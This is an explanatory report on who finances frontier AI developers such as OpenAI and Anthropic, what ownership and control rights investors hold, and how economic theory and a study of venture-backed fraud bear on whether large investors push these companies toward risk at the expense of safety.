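# How Large Investors Affect Risk-Taking and Safety at AI Companies

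## Who finances frontier AI developers, and what rights the money buys

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones at the end of 2026 are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceX, the rocket company, whose AI division Elon Musk founded as xAI. Google and Meta can fund their models from advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such income when they started and grew on outside money, much of it from a few very large investors: Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Here, a large investor is one whose stake or funding is big enough that its decisions alone matter to the company.

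Many people who worry about AI safety suspect that large investors push AI companies to grow faster and to weaken their internal controls, the procedures a company uses to check its own conduct, from accounting to reviewing a model before release. Nobody has measured this effect directly, because there are perhaps five companies to study, the ownership of some has changed almost every year, and there is no comparable developer without investors. Most of the indirect evidence cannot be understood without knowing who invested and what they received in return.

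### Why the sums are so large

Computing capacity is the main expense. A developer needs huge numbers of specialised chips to train models and run them for customers, and it has to reserve them years ahead because the data centres must be built first. When Anthropic announced its Series H funding in 2026, it listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity with Amazon and five more with Google and the chip firm Broadcom, plus access to chips at SpaceX's Colossus sites. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.

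Anthropic has spent little of what it raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports from the company's October filing that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. So the capital mainly backs Anthropic's long-term commitments rather than covering losses. A supplier about to build a data centre for Anthropic, for example, wants to know that Anthropic can still pay the rent in 2033.

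OpenAI's fundraising shows how few investors can supply the amounts it needs. In a funding round, a company sells new shares to a group of investors at one agreed valuation. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), OpenAI's spring round included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. These three companies accounted for nine tenths of the total. The Information pointed out at the time that these were commitments and not necessarily cash. Amazon put up only $15 billion at the start.

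### The kinds of investor

Venture funds were early investors in frontier AI developers. A venture fund pools money from pension schemes, endowments and rich families and buys stakes in many young companies, expecting most to disappoint and a few to return many times the investment. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) lists Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Sequoia among Anthropic's backers. As funding rounds grew, investors that had traditionally waited for a stock market listing joined in. Anthropic's $13 billion Series F included Lightspeed but also the mutual fund manager Fidelity, the Ontario Teachers' pension plan and the trading firm Jane Street (Anthropic, 2025).

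SoftBank, a Japanese holding company under Masayoshi Son, makes venture-style investments larger than any ordinary venture fund could, partly with borrowed money. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) set out a plan to invest $30 billion through its Vision Fund 2 in three equal instalments, funded at first by bridge loans. The last instalment went through on 1 October, funded by bonds SoftBank had sold in September, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on SoftBank's results. SoftBank has now invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI. It has lenders and bondholders to satisfy, which a sovereign fund usually does not.

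Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are strategic investors, meaning that they are also suppliers, customers or competitors of the companies they invest in. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from the quarterly filing that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee, own a large part of its equity and sell rival models to the same customers. From January to September 2026, roughly 44% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who bought Claude through a cloud provider's marketplace.

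*Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) interprets these stakes as hedges. If Google's own models lose to Claude, Google still owns part of Anthropic. That seems right as far as it goes, but a hedge gives the investor a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, not to win outright. The investor also earns cloud fees whether or not Anthropic wins.

Sovereign funds invest a state's money, often for the long term and sometimes to serve national aims such as access to the technology. Nolan lists funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's owners, and Verdict lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among the investors in OpenAI's 2026 round.

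Public shareholders are the newest group. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. A small shareholder has almost no say individually but can sell on any trading day, so public shareholders influence the company mostly through the share price. OpenAI has so far let individuals invest only through banks, an arrangement that raised about $3 billion in the 2026 round. It submitted listing papers confidentially in June and had not settled on a date, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

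### What an investor gets for the money

Every investment contract allocates cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights are claims on the company's profits or sale value, so someone who owns 5% of the ordinary shares gets 5% of any dividend. Control rights are powers over decisions, through votes, board seats or vetoes. Someone with 51% of the votes, for example, can usually choose the directors. In a simple company, each share carries one vote and investors hold both kinds of rights in proportion to their shares, but frontier AI developers mostly separate the two.

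The board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. An investor with a board seat nominates a director who votes on these matters, though the law obliges that director to serve the company rather than the investor. A board observer attends meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote; Microsoft held such a position at OpenAI for some months from late 2023. A veto lets an investor block a listed action, as when a venture fund's contract forbids the startup to sell itself without the fund's consent. An investor cannot use a veto to make the company do something, such as release a model.

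Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which has extra protections and converts into ordinary shares. SoftBank's latest OpenAI shares are preferred stock that converts automatically if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange. The usual protection is a liquidation preference, a right to a fixed payment ahead of ordinary shareholders when the company is sold or wound up. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for a tenth of a company, with a preference equal to what it paid. If the company sells for $5 billion, the fund takes its $1 billion preference because a tenth of the price would be only $500 million. If the company sells for $20 billion, the fund converts its shares and takes $2 billion. The fund receives $1 billion at any price between $1 billion and $10 billion, so within that range only the founders and employees gain or lose when the price changes.

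Non-voting stock carries a normal share of the profits but no general vote. Anthropic's Class N shares are the leading example, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their holders as "primarily strategic business partners". According to the same filing, the co-founders' company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Amazon still holds Anthropic notes that, according to Lichtenberg, would raise its stake to 23.6% if fully converted. An ownership percentage that excludes such notes can therefore substantially understate an investor's interest.

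Conditional funding is money that an investor promises but pays only if the company meets a stated condition. Of Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic receives and uses AMD's chips. The listing condition rewards going public and the delivery condition rewards buying chips, but neither rewards testing a model properly.

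OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This structure legally allows directors to accept lower returns for the sake of safety. It does little to compel them to do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over the balance, and those shareholders have a financial interest in higher returns.

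### Who holds what in December 2026

Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The 2026 round valued the company at $730 billion before the new investment and $852 billion after it, so a shareholder who bought nothing would keep 730/852, or about 86%, of its earlier percentage. That would reduce Microsoft's stake to about 23%, or 24% if Amazon has not yet paid its conditional $35 billion and OpenAI has not issued the matching shares. Microsoft also bought some shares in the round, so its actual stake is probably a little higher.

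The same method gives the stakes that Amazon and Nvidia acquired. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* values the stake of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, at over $180 billion after the new round, which comes to a little over a fifth of the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025.

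| Developer | Main outside holders and stakes | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, roughly 23–24% (estimate); SoftBank, about 13%; Nvidia, about 3.5% from the 2026 round (estimate); Amazon, about 2% for its first $15 billion and about 6% if it pays the full $50 billion (estimate) | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board, whatever the investors' percentages |
| Anthropic | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4%; smaller holdings for Nvidia, Microsoft and others | Amazon and Google have no general vote; holders of ordinary listed shares together have 49.9% of it |
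| SpaceX's AI division | None directly; investors own shares in SpaceX | Elon Musk holds a majority at SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | None directly; Alphabet, Google's parent, owns all of it, and fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock are among Alphabet's largest outside holders | Alphabet's two founders hold a majority between them |
| Meta | None in the AI work separately; Vanguard and BlackRock are again among the largest outside holders | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority |

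No outside investor in the table holds a majority of the votes, so anyone who believes that investors run these companies has to explain how they do it without one.

### Leverage without votes

The explanation, if there is one, is informal leverage, meaning influence without control rights, such as the power to withhold computing capacity or the next round of money. Suppliers' leverage is the most obvious. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its cloud providers may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Some of this leverage is legally enforceable, though it doesn't come from owning shares. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if the rent goes unpaid, but cautions that these rights are not evidence that a supplier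 has used them to press Anthropic on anything. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI includes access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, which may well be worth more to Microsoft than a board seat.

Fixed spending commitments can put pressure on a company even when no investor does. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Together, these commitments average nearly $28 billion a year while both contracts run. If Anthropic held back a model for six months because its tests looked bad, it would lose the revenue and still owe the payments.

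Investors also depend on the developers. Losing a customer worth 11% of its revenue would hurt Microsoft. Anthropic sells through all three of the largest clouds and buys capacity from several suppliers, which reduces each one's leverage over it. It also has $131 billion in cash, and Zinner says it will keep about $117 billion more from its listing and the accompanying private share sale. Together, these sums would cover its commitments for the next twelve months about three and a half times over. A company in that position can refuse an investor's terms. OpenAI had less room to refuse in the spring of 2026, when $35 billion of Amazon's money was still subject to conditions.

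### Three claims to keep apart

"Investors make AI less safe" sounds like one claim, but it is three, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether large investors want an AI company to take more risk than it otherwise would depends on the investor. A venture fund with fifty other investments can absorb a failure that would ruin a founder. But a cloud company that resells the model under its own name could damage its reputation if the model does something terrible, and a fund invested across the whole economy would suffer losses on its other holdings in a catastrophe.

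*Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* (2024), an essay from a training programme for AI safety researchers, argues that investors are unlikely to be able to force a developer to train a dangerous model against its own judgement. It points out that investors regularly fail to stop companies from making foolish decisions and going bankrupt, as happened at the crypto exchange FTX. Investors can still shape the industry more slowly, without giving orders, through their choice of which developers to fund, and companies that don't pursue profit tend not to get funded. The essay argues that investors' power probably differs by company, type of decision and timescale, which fits the table above. For example, Amazon cannot vote on whether Anthropic releases a model next month, but its willingness to fund and supply Anthropic over ten years affects how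 many models the company can build.

The remaining claim is that safety suffers. Even an investor who wants risk and can impose it may only be imposing commercial risk, such as the risk to shareholders' money from ordering $100 billion of chips before the customers exist. That is different from the risk to other people's lives from cutting short the tests on a model that could help somebody build a weapon. Commercial risk can lead to safety risk, since a company with bills to pay has a reason to hurry its tests. But it doesn't have to, because testing also costs money, and a well-funded developer can better afford both the staff who do it and the delay when the results are bad.

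## Economic theory: when a large investor wants more risk

Whether a large investor wants an AI company to take more risk depends mostly on how much of the gains the investor would keep and how much of the damage it would bear. Economists have studied both for decades, mainly for ordinary companies, banks and startups. Their models give conflicting answers because they rest on different assumptions about what else the investor owns and who bears the losses.

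### Why a large holder bothers to check

In a company with a million shareholders who hold equal stakes, one of them might suspect that management is wasting $100 million. An investigation would cost $5 million and bring that shareholder $100, so nobody investigates. *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) showed that a large minority shareholder partly solves this free-rider problem. Someone with 20% of the shares would gain $20 million from the same investigation and has good reason to pay for it.

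In *Blockholders*, a survey of this literature, Edmans and Holderness (2017) write the rule as c ≤ αΔ. A shareholder who owns a fraction α of the company steps in if the cost c is no more than that fraction of the gain Δ. Shareholders as a group benefit from intervention whenever c is below Δ, so even a 20% holder steps in too rarely. Splitting the 20% equally among ten investors weakens the incentive further, since each would gain only $2 million from an investigation that costs $5 million.

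Edmans and Holderness show that if better management raises a company's value by a fixed proportion, an investor's incentive to improve management depends on the dollar value of its stake, not the percentage. A small percentage stake in a company as large as OpenAI can therefore give an investor a substantial incentive. A reform that added 0.1% to OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would be worth about $30 million to Nvidia, on its estimated 3.5% stake, which would pay for many auditors.

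Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997) point out in *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm* that managers who expect a powerful shareholder to overrule them have less reason to look for new projects. The company then ends up with fewer ideas, even if the shareholder is right every time it steps in. The best stake is therefore large enough for the shareholder to catch waste but small enough to leave managers some freedom. At an AI developer, the projects managers don't pursue could as easily be new safety methods as new products.

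Δ includes only gains to shareholders. A 15% holder therefore has reason to look for accounting fraud, theft of the company's models, or a flaw that would drive customers away, but not to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon, unless the company would lose money through lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity. So large investors may well improve a developer's accounts and computer security without improving the rest of its safety testing.

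### Who bears the losses

Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they put in. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, worked out how this affects decisions when the company owes money. In their extreme case, an entrepreneur puts $10,000 into a firm that borrows $100 million. Almost any gamble with a huge payoff then looks attractive to the entrepreneur, because the lenders would bear nearly all of the loss.

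A less extreme example shows how the incentive works. Suppose a company owes its lenders 80 and can choose between two projects. The safe one pays 100 for certain, so the lenders get 80 and the owners get 20. The risky one has an equal chance of paying 160 or nothing, for an average of 80. That is 20 less than the safe project pays, but the owners now have an even chance of keeping 80, so their average rises from 20 to 40. The lenders' average falls from 80 to 40. Jensen and Meckling compare the owners' shares to an option to buy the firm from its lenders by paying off the debt. An option becomes more valuable when the possible outcomes are further apart.

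Lenders anticipate this temptation, so they lend less, charge more, or restrict what the company may do under the loan. Because the owners bear the cost, they have a reason to offer audited accounts and accept limits. People whom an AI model might harm have no such contract with OpenAI and cannot charge it more when it takes a bigger risk. This is probably the most important difference between ordinary corporate finance and AI safety.

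Liability law can fill the gap by making the company pay for harm afterwards, but only up to the value of its assets. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets are too small to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, explains that compulsory insurance can help because the insurer charges the company for the expected loss before any accident. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that could never pay the damages has no reason to insure against them.

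Investors' money reduces this problem in one respect. With $131 billion in cash, Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion accident, so it has a reason to prevent one, whereas a poorer developer might not. But it could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. Liability may also be hard to prove, partly because AI systems and the companies that make them lack transparency, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The report also warns that a company may cut corners on safety if it expects governments to rescue it because they would find its failure too costly, in which case taxpayers would share the losses too.

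Anthropic's fixed commitments to its suppliers work somewhat like debt, because suppliers' claims rank ahead of shareholders' if the company fails. The larger those commitments are relative to the company's value, the more its shareholders resemble the owners Jensen and Meckling describe.

### Why venture funds want gambles

Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that venture capital funds push for risks that founders are reluctant to take. This reverses the older theory, in which funds restrain founders by sitting on the board, handing over money in stages and replacing founders who perform badly.

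They start from how venture funds make money, citing data in which about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. The data came from a large backer of venture funds and was published by Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Suppose a fund puts equal sums into twenty startups. Nineteen return nothing and one returns sixty times the investment, so the fund triples its money. If one of the nineteen had repaid its investment, the total would have risen only from 60 to 61 times the sum put into each startup. The fund's managers also typically take a fifth of the profits and no share of the losses, which gives them another reason to prefer long shots.

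Founders usually have most of their wealth and their careers tied up in one company, so they cannot spread the risk. About three quarters of founders receive nothing when their company is sold or wound up, according to research that Broughman and Wansley cite. A fund that wants more risk therefore has to persuade the founder to accept it. The fund cannot easily write "take big risks" into a contract, so the bargain is unspoken. The fund lets the founder sell some shares early if the company grows and keep the job if it struggles. If the company fails, the fund limits the harm to the founder, for example by arranging a new job or a face-saving sale to a firm that wants the staff.

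Broughman and Wansley illustrate the bargain with a startup that needs $20 million, half now and half later. The founder chooses a strategy after receiving the first $10 million. Everyone then learns whether early luck was good or bad, and the parties agree on the second $10 million. At that point a strict fund may replace the founder, while a founder-friendly fund may buy some of her shares. After a second piece of good or bad luck, a buyer acquires the company. The four possible outcomes are equally likely.

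| Early luck, later luck | Sale price with the cautious strategy ($ million) | Sale price with the risky strategy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 12 | 0 |
| Bad, good | 25 | 50 |
| Good, bad | 20 | 0 |
| Good, good | 75 | 150 |
| Average | 33 | 50 |

The fund cares about the average payoff, so it prefers the risky strategy. The founder's satisfaction rises with the square root of her wealth, so $4 million is only twice as good to her as $1 million. If the fund buys ordinary shares, she chooses caution, which gives her about $13 million on average. She prefers this to the risky strategy, which at the same opening share price would give her about $22.6 million on average but nothing half the time.

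The founder prefers the risky strategy once the fund holds preferred stock. Broughman and Wansley assume a type that gives the fund its $20 million back first and then a share of whatever remains. The amount left to divide is the sale price minus $20 million, or zero if the company sells for less than that. The cautious strategy leaves $0, $5 million, $0 and $55 million, while the risky one leaves $0, $30 million, $0 and $130 million. The founder had preferred the cautious strategy because the company would still sell for $12 million or $20 million if her later luck was bad, but now the fund takes all of that money. She gets nothing in those cases under either strategy, so she does better with the risky one, which leaves more to divide when her later luck is good.

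The founder's payout averages $30 million, but it is so risky that she would accept a certain $12.75 million instead. Suppose the fund offers to buy about 3% of the final proceeds from her for $2 million if her early luck is good. On average, the fund breaks even and her payout stays at $30 million, but the gamble is now worth about $15.2 million to her instead of $12.75 million.

In the same example, oversight can disappear even though everyone acts sensibly. A strict fund would raise the company's value by 10% whenever early luck was bad, but the founder would lose control, which she values at $2 million. Counting her enjoyment of the job, the strict fund's offer is worth $14.7 million to her and the friendly fund's offer, with the early share sale, is worth $17.2 million. She therefore chooses the friendly fund, which leaves the company with weaker oversight than would have maximised its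 value.

This theory fits a startup in its first years much better than it fits frontier AI developers such as Meta, or Anthropic in 2026. The result depends heavily on the square-root assumption, under which the first $2 million means a great deal to someone who otherwise has nothing. If the founder had $100 million elsewhere, the early sale would be worth only about $0.16 million to her instead of about $2.5 million. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are already so wealthy that selling $2 million of their shares would make little difference to them.

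The kind of preferred stock matters too. Investors often hold convertible preferred stock, which gives them either their money back or a share of the sale price, but not both. In the earlier example of a fund that paid $1 billion for a tenth of a company, the other owners keep all of each extra dollar when the sale price is just below $10 billion, but only ninety cents of each extra dollar above that. If they gamble near that price, they can lose more if the gamble fails than they gain if it succeeds, so the preference may discourage risk. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much for most startups, which struggle to sell at a profit. Any incentive that SoftBank's preferred shares create at OpenAI will end if OpenAI goes public and the shares convert to common stock.

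The gambles in the model are commercial, but the investor advice that Broughman and Wansley quote extends to internal controls. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor who co-founded LinkedIn, tells fast-growing startups to "let fires burn", meaning to leave long-term problems until they threaten the company. He also suggests that a startup in a hurry might invest less in security and build its quality checks only once things start to break. At Zenefits, an insurance startup, a director from Andreessen Horowitz told the chief executive to hire five times as many salespeople as planned. Zenefits also let people without licences sell insurance. Broughman and Wansley chose Zenefits, WeWork and Uber to illustrate their theory, so these cases are weak evidence of how often funds apply this pressure. Statistical studies of startups are better suited to measuring that.

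### Owners of the whole market

Universal owners have a financial reason to want to avoid a catastrophe, because they hold so much of the economy that harm done by one company lowers the value of their other holdings. Hansen and Lott (1996), in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*, showed that shareholders who own a bit of everything want companies to take account of the damage they do to one another, rather than each maximising its own value. On this argument, an index fund with shares in Alphabet and thousands of other companies should want Google DeepMind to be careful, because a disaster would cost the fund far more on its other holdings than a successful model would earn it.

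Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, tested this idea on climate change and concluded that its promise is greatly overstated. His first objection is that most companies are private or have an influential shareholder who can ignore an index fund. This applies fully to OpenAI, which is still private, and to Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which their founders control.

Tallarita also points out that harm affects index funds only when it reaches large companies. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but supply only 8% of the revenue of companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. Harm to a small shopkeeper in Lagos would hardly affect such a portfolio. Fund managers also have conflicting duties, since each runs dozens of funds with different holdings. Investors in a technology fund may profit from an AI boom that investors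 in a general fund would prefer to slow.

His argument about time has less force for AI. Stock markets discount the future at 7% a year or more, while most experts would discount climate damage at between 1% and 3%. A loss of 100 in thirty years counts as 13 today at a 7% rate and 55 at 2%. If the loss is only five years away, it counts as 71 and 91. People who expect dangerous AI soon should worry less about investors' short-sightedness and more about whether those investors have any say in what AI companies do.

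An opinion piece in Institutional Investor argues that people who invest in AI developers through private funds mostly have no votes and learn only what the fund's manager chooses to tell them. It also says that almost nobody asks these managers whether they examined safety before investing. This is one writer's impression, not a survey, but if it is right, pension funds with good reason to fear a catastrophe are helping to fund AI models without asking about safety.

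### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates how these incentives combine. A developer can choose a cautious plan worth $100 billion for certain or a fast plan with a 10% chance of paying $1.5 trillion and a 90% chance of paying nothing. The fast plan also has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm to other people. On average, the fast plan earns the owners $150 billion, $50 billion more than the cautious plan, but it costs outsiders $100 billion, so the world as a whole loses $50 billion.

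An investor who owns a share *s* of the company and bears a share *u* of the outside harm gains 50*s* from the fast plan and loses 100*u*, so it prefers the fast plan when *s* is more than twice *u*. If *u* is 5%, an investor with *s* = 20% gains 10, loses 5 and prefers the fast plan, while an investor with *s* = 3% gains 1.5, loses 5 and prefers caution. They disagree only because one owns more of the company, since both bear the same share of the harm. The larger stake that makes an investor a better monitor of waste therefore also makes it more willing to take the risk.

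Whether an investor prefers speed or caution is very sensitive to the chance of disaster. The 20% holder would switch to caution if that chance rose above 2%, and the 3% holder would switch to speed if it fell below 0.3%. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new model that precisely, so two investors with identical holdings could easily disagree about speed and caution because their estimates differ.

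Setting *u* at 5% is also generous, because it means the investor bears a twentieth of all the harm. Most of what people lose in a catastrophe, above all their lives, is not part of any investor's portfolio. At *u* = 0.5%, even the 3% holder prefers the fast plan.

Liability has a limited effect because the company can pay only what it has. Suppose that the harm can happen only if the model succeeds, and that courts then take everything the company has. The company would pay 1,500 of the 10,000 in harm. On average, the owners' gain would fall from 50 to 35 and the uncompensated harm from 100 to 85, but the 20% holder would still want the fast plan. With full insurance, every shareholder who cares about the average result would choose caution, because an insurer would charge at least 100, leaving the fast plan worth 50. But no insurer could pay out $10 trillion, so a real policy would cover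 only part of the harm.

Competition also weakens the case for caution. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, describes a collective-action problem in which a developer that slows down bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful rivals. Suppose a rival's launch would cut the cautious plan's value from 100 to 40, and the rival would cause half of the expected harm anyway. The fast plan now gains the owners 110 and adds only 50 of expected harm. The 3% holder, with *u* back at 5%, gains 3.3 and loses 2.5, so it switches to the fast plan even though it is no more reckless than before.

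The example also assumes that investors care only about average returns. An investor with a very large share of its wealth in one developer would want to avoid a 90% chance of getting nothing. Edmans and Holderness cite theoretical work by Dhillon and Rossetto in which large holders make companies reject risky projects that would be profitable on average, because the holders have too much at stake in one firm. SoftBank, with $64.6 billion in OpenAI, might be such a holder. But it borrowed part of the money, which encourages risk-taking for the reason Jensen and Meckling gave, and neither theory establishes which effect is stronger.

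For strategic investors, *s* and *u* need a further adjustment. Amazon's cloud fees raise its *s* above its 14.6% stake in Anthropic, and the risk to its reputation from reselling Claude raises its *u*. It is hard to say whether *s* or *u* should rise more.

### When the founder sells early

Suppose a founder owns 10% of the same developer, has no other wealth, and has the square-root preferences that Broughman and Wansley assume. The cautious plan gives her 10 for certain. The fast plan gives her a one-in-ten chance of 150, which she values the same as a certain 1.5, so she refuses it. Her fear of losing everything also protects outsiders, even if she isn't thinking of them.

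If she sells nine tenths of her stake at the cautious plan's valuation, she has 9 in cash and still owns 1% of the company. The cautious plan then leaves her with 10 in total. The fast plan leaves her with at least 9 and a one-in-ten chance of another 15. She values the fast plan at about 10.2, so she now prefers it. She changes her mind only after selling about four fifths of her stake. If she sold only a fifth, she would value the fast plan at about 5.7, more than before but still well below 10.

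*Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) describes a possible benefit of such sales. A founder who sells shares and buys a broad mix of other assets becomes more like a universal owner, and one who still controls the company can act on those broader interests. At 25 large technology-focused firms, Dharmapala and Khanna found that controlling shareholders had between about 50% and nearly 100% of their wealth in the company they controlled, with more than 90% at Amazon and Facebook. Founders could diversify more than this, because special voting shares let many of them sell without losing control. Anthropic's co-founders have an unusually clear opportunity to do so, since their voting control does not depend on how many ordinary shares they keep. Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that founders keep their shares partly because they are too optimistic about their own companies and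 partly to postpone capital gains tax.

In the worked example, the benefit they describe is tiny. Suppose the harm falls evenly on assets worth 100,000. A founder with 10 spread across those assets bears 0.01% of the harm. Judged by average outcomes alone, she would oppose the fast plan only if she owned less than 0.02% of the developer, or one five-hundredth of her original stake. She would lose most of her fear of failure long before her stake fell that low, so on financial grounds alone, an early sale makes a founder more willing to take risks. Dharmapala and Khanna likewise conclude that controlling shareholders typically have weak financial reasons to prevent harm to others, and that governments need to regulate such harm. Their analysis leaves out personal conviction, which may outweigh these financial incentives for founders who believe that their own technology could kill people.

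### What would count against each theory

| Theory | What it predicts for AI companies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Large holders monitor | Developers with a large, well-informed investor find costly errors and fraud sooner than similar developers with scattered owners | Large investors with board seats miss or ignore losses that a cheap check would have found, as often as small investors do |
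| Limited liability | Developers take less care over harms too large for them to pay for, and compulsory insurance makes them more careful | Developers with little to lose test equally dangerous models as thoroughly as developers with much to lose |
| Venture funds seek risk | Founders with little other wealth speed up releases and loosen checks after taking venture money, and more so after large early share sales | Funds press such founders to slow down, or the founders' decisions do not change after the money arrives |
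| Universal owners dislike catastrophe | Broadly invested funds vote for safety measures that cost the developer money, wherever they have a vote | The same funds vote against such measures while expecting a disaster to cost them more than the measures would |

The two theories' predictions differ most clearly when a venture fund takes a board seat at a young developer. Under the monitoring theory, internal controls should improve, at least where they protect shareholders' money. On Broughman and Wansley's account, a founder-friendly fund will instead leave the controls weak and push for growth. Comparing each board's decisions before and after the investment would help show which prediction is right, but private companies rarely publish records of those decisions.

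## Statistical studies of venture-backed companies

Board minutes are private, but founders who lie to investors sometimes end up in court, and court records are public. In *Venture Fraud*, Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) linked lawsuits to data on who owned and ran American startups to find what distinguished those accused of fraud. Fraud was more common where founders controlled the board, where investors owned less of the company, and where there were more investors. These results give some reason to doubt that powerful investors are the main danger.

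### How they gathered the cases

The researchers used PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments, to identify venture-backed startups founded since 2000, then searched for them in several sets of records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, had brought 124 civil cases, and the Department of Justice had brought 77 criminal cases. Westlaw, a legal database, contained 200 lawsuits that had ended in a ruling or settlement. Another 204 were shareholder class actions against startups that had recently gone public. Some companies appeared in more than one source, so the cases involved 512 companies. Adding 85 suits that judges had dismissed or plaintiffs had withdrawn, and 17 allegations from news reports, brought the total to 614.

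Dyck and colleagues kept the dismissed suits because judges often dismiss a case without deciding whether the accusation is true. For example, investors in Spartan Micro accused its chief executive of hiding severe financial distress, but the judge sent the dispute to arbitration because a contract required it. "Fraud" in this research therefore means alleged fraud, and some of the accused companies are presumably innocent.

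Most of the accusations concern money or customers. JPMorgan sued the founders of the startup Frank, which it had agreed to buy for $175 million, for saying that Frank had about 4.25 million student users when it had closer to 300,000. A suit against the founder of Bolt, a payments company once valued at $11 billion, alleged that he borrowed $30 million against the company's assets and removed directors who tried to protect it.

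The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. In a November 2025 draft, Dyck and colleagues used 550 core cases and estimated that fraud was 17% more likely when investors owned 10 percentage points less of the company. By February 2026, they had 614 cases and the estimate had risen to 22%. The latest revision covers 654 startups. In its abstract, Dyck and colleagues reach the same conclusions but no longer give these percentages.

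### Predicting when a fraud starts

The February version follows 78,852 startups year by year, for a total of 769,016 company-years. A startup accused of fraud stays in the data until the year the alleged fraud began. The others stay until they close, are acquired or go public. Alleged frauds began in 519 of the company-years, or 0.067%.

Dyck and colleagues then compared startups of similar age, valuation, funding and board size in the same industry and year to estimate how this yearly chance varies with the board, the investors and the funding terms. They also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything permanent about the company, such as a dishonest founder.

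| Feature of the startup | Difference | Yearly chance of fraud, relative to the average | Same difference within one company over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders control the board | Yes rather than no | 88% higher | 116% higher |
| Investors' combined ownership | 10 points lower | 22% higher | 31% higher |
| Number of investors | 4.8 rather than 3.8 | 8.4% higher | 27% higher |
| Share of investors who are not independent venture funds | 10 points higher | 8.4% higher | 16% higher |
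| Share of capital with a liquidation preference above the sum invested | 10 points higher | 15% higher | 45% higher |

By this definition, founders control a board if they and other executives hold more than half the seats, or if they hold exactly half and investors hold fewer. Fraud is rare, so the 88% amounts to only about six extra frauds a year among 10,000 startups.

Each additional investor has a smaller effect than the last. Under the same formula, going from 20 investors to 21 would raise the chance of fraud by less than 2%. The result for liquidation preferences fits Broughman and Wansley's argument that these terms make founders more willing to gamble, though here the gamble is fraud, which is illegal.

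A startup's valuation also strongly predicted fraud. A 10% higher valuation was associated with a 28% higher chance of fraud, while raising 10% more money was associated with only a 2.4% higher chance. Dyck and colleagues suggest that a high valuation commits founders to growth they may not achieve, which tempts them to fake it. Another possible explanation is that regulators and lawyers prefer to pursue companies with more money to pay a penalty.

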